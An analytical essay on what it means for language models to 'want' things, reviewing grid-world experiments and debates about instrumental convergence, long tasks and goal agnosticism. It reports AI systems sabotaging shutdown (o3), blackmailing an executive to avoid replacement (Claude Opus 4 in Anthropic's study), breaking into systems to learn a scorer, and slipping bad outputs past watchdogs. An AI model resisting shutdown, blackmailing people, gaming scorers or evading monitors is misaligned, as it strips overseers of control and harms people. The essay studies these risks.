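A game with a useless key comes closer to the tied choices that the tester needs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model seemed to respond to the task rather than to the look of a particular grid.

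In one version, the model had to collect a key to get through a door, and it succeeded every time. The experimenters then removed the door and left the key where it was. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. A third version had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal in 71 percent, compared with 76 percent on the same grid without the key.

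Nobody had asked the model to collect useless keys, so this looks like a preference that the task didn't supply. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which seems right, because the prompt explained what keys and doors were for, and in most games that mention a key, the player needs it. The behavior could also be a habit, like that of the rat that keeps going to where the water used to be. If it is a preference, it is conditional, because nothing suggests that the model would look for keys while fixing a bug or writing a poem.

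Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the network's internal activity, and could recover a rough map of where the model and the goal were. Many of the model's wrong moves might make sense on a slightly wrong map, but someone who saw only the moves would take them for a lack of interest in the goal. Probes can therefore help distinguish a model that is mistaken about where things are from one that is indifferent to the goal. But having a map that includes the goal isn't evidence that the model wants to reach it, since a good commentator on the game would need the same map.

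Xu and Rivera, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, try to detect goal-directedness itself from a network's internal activity. They train one group of networks with sparse rewards and another with dense rewards, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, treating the sparse group as the goal-directed one. These labels are reasonable if porby is right about sparse rewards, but they assume the link between sparse rewards and goal-directedness that a test of his warning would have to establish.

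### Models that resist shutdown

Self-preservation is an obvious candidate for an unconditional preference, because models learn from the writing of people, almost all of whom want to survive. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models easy math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

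Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the goal came from the prompt, which included an instruction to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, o3 stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it, and that how often they did so depended a good deal on the wording and placement of those instructions.

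Resistance to shutdown that disappears when the priorities are clear is a conditional preference, in this case for finishing the assigned work. Resistance under clear instructions is harder to explain this way, but the models still had problems to solve. A better test for self-preservation would announce the shutdown after the last problem, when staying on no longer helps with anything the prompt asked for.

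Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in charge of email at an invented company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. The prompt gave the model a goal that the replacement threatened, but that goal can't be the whole explanation, because many models also resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have shared it. The scenario was contrived, however, with the affair and the replacement revealed in the same inbox, and a model predicting how such a story continues might well write the threat. The experiment shows that a conditional preference can appear without a direct request, but not that it exists outside stories of this kind.

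The same question about motive would come up if an agent taking a security test broke into another computer system to learn how the test's scorer worked. The test would give it a reason to care about the scorer, so its preference for learning about the scorer would be conditional on taking the test. The break-in would also be the kind of instrumental behavior porby warned about, since a model rewarded by automatic scorers may learn to find out how they work. If the agent also looked for scorers when it had no test to pass and had been told not to, that would be much better evidence of an unconditional preference.

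### Before and after later training

Finding out what later training does requires comparing a model with its earlier version. Marks and colleagues describe a small comparison of this kind, using a coin-flip test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the side that led to a task the assistant likes, while the pretrained model it came from typically didn't. Later training therefore seems to have added a preference that extends beyond the assistant's own words, which is more than the noise porby expected.

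Of these results, this one comes closest to an unconditional preference, but it falls short because the preference may concern only what text comes next, rather than the outside world, and because the test didn't include instructions to favor the other task. The test also can't show which part of the later training caused the change. Distant, sparse rewards might have caused it, or human ratings of ordinary conversations might have been enough.

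To tell these apart, someone would have to give the same tied choices to the pretrained model, the assistant before its reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the finished model. If the preference appeared only in the finished model, and in every kind of task, porby's warning would look right. Companies seldom release all three versions, so only they can run this test on the most advanced models.

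## What the choice of definition changes in arguments about AI risk

Suppose a company ran this test on its best model and found no preference that held in every context. How reassuring that would be depends on what kind of wanting the arguments about danger rely on. "Want" could mean at least three things in those arguments:

- World preference: the system ranks states of the outside world, as in porby's usage.
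- Behaviorist wanting: the system keeps bringing about some outcome despite obstacles, as in Soares's usage.
- Any preference: the system ranks anything at all, including its own outputs.

An ideal text predictor, considered across all its prompts, has preferences only about its own output, though when given a chess prompt it plays as if it wanted to win.

### Why most goals favor staying switched on

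Most goals give a capable system a reason to gather money and computing power and to stop people from shutting it down. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this argument, known as instrumental convergence because very different goals lead to the same means. It assumes that the system ranks some future states of the world above others, that it picks actions for their effects on those states, and that having resources and continuing to run help it under most such rankings.

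A simple example shows why it is plausible that most goals favor staying on. Suppose a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, being switched off ranks first in a quarter of them, so three goals in four favor staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, 99 goals in 100 favor it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and his colleagues have proved more general theorems of this kind. The example assumes that goals are drawn at random, and it is debatable how closely training resembles such a draw.

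The count also assumes that goals rank outcomes in the world. The letter program from the ten tiles ranks only its outputs. When the card shows L, it ranks "left" highest whether or not somebody is about to shut it down, so it would gain nothing by stopping them. An ideal text predictor likewise has no reason of its own to resist shutdown. Given a story in which an engineer reaches for a robot's power switch, it might well write that the robot grabs his arm, since robots in stories often do, but it would just as readily write that the robot thanks him if the story made that more likely.

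A conditional preference can supply such a reason. While card 4 is up, a clever number program has a reason to stay on until the robot reaches tile 4. A preference that the world already satisfies, such as a preference for a lit lamp to stay lit, can also supply one. But the preference has to extend some way into the future. A system that cares only about the next ten minutes has no use for a computer that takes an hour to arrive, though it may still have a reason to avoid being switched off now.

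The behaviorist definition of wanting gives a less certain result. A chess program reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. Its skill at getting past obstacles is limited to moves on the board. Whether a more general system's skill would extend to getting past the people who run it is an empirical question. We could define wanting to include resisting shutdown, but then we would have to know that a system resists shutdown before we could say that it wants anything.

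For the same reason, a goal-agnostic system has no motive to hide its workings or outwit its overseers, and porby writes in the *FAQ* that this makes simple safeguards worth having. Developers could run several automatic watchdogs and halt the system if any raises an alarm. If each of five watchdogs misses one bad output in ten, and their misses are independent, only one bad output in 100,000 gets past all five. This calculation doesn't hold for a system that wants to get a bad output through, because it can search for one that all five miss. A goal-agnostic model won't do that by itself, but a character with a harmful aim might, so the safeguard still depends on nobody running a very capable character of that kind.

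### Whether long tasks require wanting

In 2023 some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and were asking when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares answered in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The models of the time were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and he argued that this was almost the same fact as their not wanting much. His argument runs as follows:

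1. Long tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifts toward a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach the one it started with.
3. So a system that succeeds must keep turning back toward some target, and that is behaviorist wanting.

He also claimed that the target may not be the one the developers trained the system to pursue, or the one they ask for. He added that a machine that has become very good at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

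The numbered steps are close to true by definition, and Soares himself calls the point almost tautological. The additions are the alarming part, and they require a target that people didn't choose and can't change. A system can complete a long task without such a target.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize X?" without wanting X. He suggested asking it the same question about Y. For example, someone might ask a model how to get a bill through a legislature, and then how to block it. If the advice is equally good both times, the model is probably just using its knowledge of legislatures.

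On Soares's definition, a model that has tools and a prompt to get the bill passed wants it passed, provided that it adapts when it loses votes it expected. Christiano replied that people can then change what the model wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, so he accused the post of "equivocating between definitions of want." The argument that any system capable of long tasks will undermine safety measures uses "wants" in two senses. Its first premise, that a system that finishes a long task wants to finish it, is true by definition. Its second premise, that a system that wants something will undermine safety measures, depends on people being unable to control or test what the system wants.

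Another commenter defended Soares by quoting an earlier remark of his that casts doubt on whether one can separate advice from pursuit. Soares argued that the world is too complicated for a complete plan. If someone intends to run ten experiments, each with four possible results, a complete plan has to cover 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of results, and the planner has to work out in advance what it would learn from each one. Running a reasoner that interprets only the ten results that actually occur takes far less computation.

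Soares concluded that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, can respond to a hard problem in four ways. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory and time, and in either case it is useless. It can output a plan that consists of running a reasoner, and then people have to make that reasoner safe. Or it can require new observations after every step and return a single action that nobody else can evaluate, and then people have to make the oracle itself safe.

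Several people replied that asking again after every step is not so bad. A model that answers a thousand separate requests for the next good action may care only about each answer, if it cares about anything. One commenter imagined training a model to work toward objectives six months away by having a person rate how promising each hour's work seems. Such a model would more likely learn to want the rater's approval than the distant result. It might also do worse than a model trained on results, though the commenter didn't claim to know by how much. But training on six-month results would be extremely expensive.

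Wanting the rater's approval is still a world preference, and a system that could get approval by fooling the rater would have a reason to do so. But its wants would cover only the next hour, which leaves much less scope for the plans that instrumental convergence predicts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and AI safety researcher, agreed with Christiano that the danger lies in wants that people can't notice or control, but he objected to making that condition part of the definition. In his view, wants that people can notice and control are still wants, and language models with suitable prompts and scaffolds already had some, though fewer than people have. He placed much of his hope in models that write out their reasoning where people can read it, and he was studying what happens when that fails, for example when a model uses euphemisms while it considers whether to be disloyal. If the reasoning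 stays honest and visible up to human-level AI and beyond, he thought, "we are in pretty good shape."

Much of this disagreement is therefore about the word "want", since Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed on what a prompted model does and on which additional property would make it dangerous. Kokotajlo's usage has the advantage that the same word applies when a want stops being controllable. Christiano's objection is still valid against anyone who shows that a system wants something in the mild sense and treats that as proof of danger.

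Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, found a more substantial disagreement in the same thread. In the agents of 2023, people supplied the long-term direction through prompts and software they understood, and the language model, which they didn't understand, didn't need a long-term goal. He thought this arrangement might plausibly last, which would contradict Soares. He also said it would end if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved a good way in that direction, so his argument is less reassuring now than when he made it.

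Turner tried to draw a testable prediction from the dispute. He gave a 70 percent chance that by December 1, 2025, AI systems could write novels that would win at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookstore. If that happened, he gave an 85 percent chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The chance of both is about 60 percent (0.7 × 0.85). He expected most agency to come from scaffolds that prompt for it, with no general goals in the model.

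Another commenter replied that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement. Turner suggested using human judgment, for instance by polling researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. His deadline has passed, but a count of good novels wouldn't decide the matter, because it wouldn't measure how tool-like the systems were.

Success at long tasks in general has the same limitation as evidence. Agents now finish much longer tasks than they could in 2023, but both Soares and Turner expected this. Today's agents do want more in the behaviorist sense, as Soares said they would. But an agent's record depends on the model, the scaffold and the instructions, so the record alone can't show which of them makes the agent persist. Experiments that change the instructions are more informative, but their results are mixed. OpenAI's o3 stopped resisting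 shutdown once the instructions made its priorities clear, while some other models still interfered with shutdown.

In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, one reviewer voted strongly against including Soares's post because they thought its argument was unclear and ignored the real counterarguments. The reviewer did value its point that people who worry about AI are glad when models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, while investors see this as a defect to fix. That reason to be glad disappears to the extent that investors succeed in fixing it.

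The reviewer also gave reasons why a system that wants a long-term goal need not be a disaster. Developers could design the system's wants so that betrayal never looks attractive, or give it a stronger wish to act with integrity, which would override the goal whenever the two conflicted. People could also keep humans in the loop instead of building autonomous systems. The wish for integrity fits poorly with goal agnosticism. If it concerned effects on people and held under every input, it would violate porby's ban, although it might make the system safer.

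### Whether people will turn tools into agents

One commenter on Soares's post thought it hardly mattered whether wanting emerges in a model on its own, because people will add it. An assistant that answers all of someone's email is worth more than one that drafts a single reply. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued years earlier that systems that act will tend to beat those that only advise.

In the *FAQ*, porby grants most of this, including that those who compete displace those who don't, that a strong optimizer aimed at a goal does better at it than a system that isn't, and that a little more agency helps with a wide range of tasks. In the discussion of Soares's post, he also tried to argue against his own position. A scaffold becomes more useful as it gets better at overcoming obstacles, harder problems call for handing it more decisions, and each success encourages the next step. After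 enough steps, the whole system could be dangerous even though nobody had trained a network with goals about the world.

His main reply is that users want more optimization only if they expect it to go toward what they care about. A strong optimizer in a complicated environment tends to meet the stated goal in ways the user never thought to exclude, like the simulated figure that shoots across the line at Mach 7, which is no use to a studio that wanted it to walk. porby points out that this kind of failure, called reward hacking and usually described as a safety problem, also makes the system less useful, and that users can see it long before anything lethal happens. He includes a graph in which such failures spread as the optimizer gets stronger and the environment easier to exploit, but he admits in a footnote that he made it up, so it illustrates his view without adding evidence for it.

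Weaker optimization doesn't make a bad goal safe. A satisficer stops once a result is good enough, and a quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of the actions a person might take. Porby says that a quantilizer given the wrong goal may still act like a tireless human psychopath. He recommends that people stop specifying goals by hand, rely on the model's understanding of what they mean, and avoid full-strength optimization so that they can correct mistakes. He sees about a 70 percent chance that some roughly goal-agnostic designs can provide strongly superhuman abilities in this way, and he expects companies to prefer them because they work better.

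Uselessness protects people only if the user notices the failure and bears the loss. A commenter on the *FAQ* gave the example of a stock-trading company that tells an AI system to maximize profits. Suppose the system makes $10 million by insider trading, and regulators have a 5 percent chance of catching it and fining the company $40 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so the system is useful to the company, which gains $8 million on average while other investors lose $10 million.

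The commenter also pointed out that a company may trust its system too much and make an irreversible mistake. If many small problems come first, agents will get a bad reputation and companies will be careful, but the large problem might come first. porby replied that the worst failures require a longer series of errors and should therefore be rarer. He expected plenty of visible early failures, which would frighten companies into caution, especially if the law made them liable, but he said this did not guarantee safety.

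Uselessness therefore seems to offer real but narrow protection. It works against an optimizer that fails to do what its owner wants, but does little about one that serves its owner well at other people's expense. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on long tasks to produce agents that people find useful enough to pay for. This is some evidence against porby's suspicion that such training would make models useless before it made them dangerous.

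Another commenter worried that if turning a goal-agnostic model into an agent is easy and brings great wealth or power, somebody will do it, and one careless group may be enough to cause a catastrophe. porby answered that he neither expected nor wanted to prevent this, since he values goal-agnostic models mainly as a foundation for agents. He thought the safer methods would also be the rewarding ones, so nobody would have to sacrifice anything to keep using them.

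Whether the model wants anything makes little difference to this argument, as long as the finished agent wants something in the behaviorist sense. porby's definition matters much more for how easily people can direct the agent than for whether they will build one.

### Harm from a system that wants nothing

An AI system, like a poison, can be dangerous without wanting anything. In the *FAQ*, porby says that goal agnosticism by itself does nothing to stop misuse, and that people should treat the abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as "riskier than nuclear weapons." If a terrorist asks such a system for help with a weapon, the system doesn't need a goal of its own to help carry out the terrorist's plan.

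In the comments, porby put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30 percent and attributed 75 to 80 percent of that to misuse. That is 22.5 to 24 percentage points, which leaves at most 7.5 for everything else. He counts accidents by people who build bad agents as misuse, so part of the larger share still involves systems that want things, even though those disasters start with what people do.

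A reader who was otherwise mostly persuaded had been waiting for porby to address how to keep such a system out of the wrong hands forever, and the answer disappointed him. It seemed to him that this would require an overwhelmingly powerful maximizer, which would bring back the original problem of giving a maximizer exactly the right goal. porby agreed that it would take something strong, but thought that a system that accepts correction would be strong enough, and that people would have one before dangerous optimizers became common. Another commenter could not see how a version that anyone could download and modify would ever be safe. porby agreed that, in the limit, releasing one would give everyone a button to end the world.

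Harm can also follow from an innocent request. The *FAQ*'s skeptic imagines a user who asks for a really good recipe and receives a program that, once run, becomes a powerful agent with none of the original system's properties. The original system produces the program because it takes "really good" much too far, not because it wants the new agent to exist. porby considers this another badly specified request. He thinks a capable model should be able to infer that a person who wants dinner doesn't want a new agent, and says GPT-4 already could. His answer depends on the model using its information about people, which goal agnosticism allows but doesn't guarantee.

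The commenter who worried about vast unintended damage imagined a system that is far better than humans at inventing nanotechnology but only slightly better at being careful. It checks the consequences of a technology with vast effects even more than people asked, then unlocks it and loses control of the result. Afterwards it reports that it could have thought harder if it had wanted to, but that it doesn't want anything.

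Suppose a system takes a thousand powerful actions, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of irreversible harm. The chance that at least one causes such harm is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If more checking cuts the risk of each action to 0.01 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent. A system that cared about the world would have a reason to do the extra checking without being asked. A goal-agnostic system does it only if its instructions or its character call for it.

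An AI's wants can therefore protect people as well as endanger them. The cautious agent that porby thinks people should build is in effect a character with a preference about the world, so his remedy adds a want that people have chosen and can change.

### Two true premises and a false conclusion

Switching between senses of "want" can also make AI seem safer than it is:

1. Language models want nothing.
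2. Only systems that want something are dangerous.
3. So language models are not dangerous.

The argument that an AI system isn't dangerous because it doesn't want anything can fail when it relies on two definitions of wanting. Here, "dangerous" means likely to get around people's attempts to stop it, which leaves out misuse and carelessness. An ideal text predictor doesn't want anything if wanting means having a preference about the world that survives every change of prompt. A system that doesn't want anything isn't dangerous if wanting has the behaviorist sense, since a system that never gets past obstacles won't get past its operators either. But a capable enough loop that uses the predictor to keep a web server running may protect its instructions from the people who wrote them, even though the predictor wants nothing in the first sense.

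If "want" keeps one meaning throughout the argument, one of the premises is plainly false. If wanting means having lasting preferences about the world, the second premise, that only systems that want something are dangerous, is false, because the loop's conditional preference is enough to make it dangerous. If wanting is defined by behavior, the first premise, that the predictor wants nothing, is false, because the same predictor overcomes whatever its opponent does at chess. If any preference counts as wanting, the first premise is false because everything has a preference, even a rock, and the second is true only for that same reason.

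The table applies one sense at a time to the main premises of all four arguments. World preferences include conditional ones unless the entry excludes them.

| Premise | World preference | Behaviorist wanting | Any preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal text predictor wants nothing | True across all prompts, doubtful under some single prompts | False under a chess prompt | False |
| Wanting gives a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Usually true, if the preference reaches far enough ahead | True only if its skill at getting past obstacles extends to shutdown | False |
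| Success at long tasks requires wanting | Probably true of the whole agent, disputed for the model inside it | Nearly true by definition of the whole agent, disputed for the model | True, but equally true of failure |
| People can't redirect a system that wants something | True if the preference is unconditional or the system can protect its instructions | Doesn't follow | False |
| People will build systems that want things | True | True | True of anything they build |
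| A badly aimed system that wants things is useless to its user | Often true, but false when other people bear the cost | Often true, but false when other people bear the cost | False |
| Only systems that want something can cause great harm | False | False | True, but only because every system qualifies |
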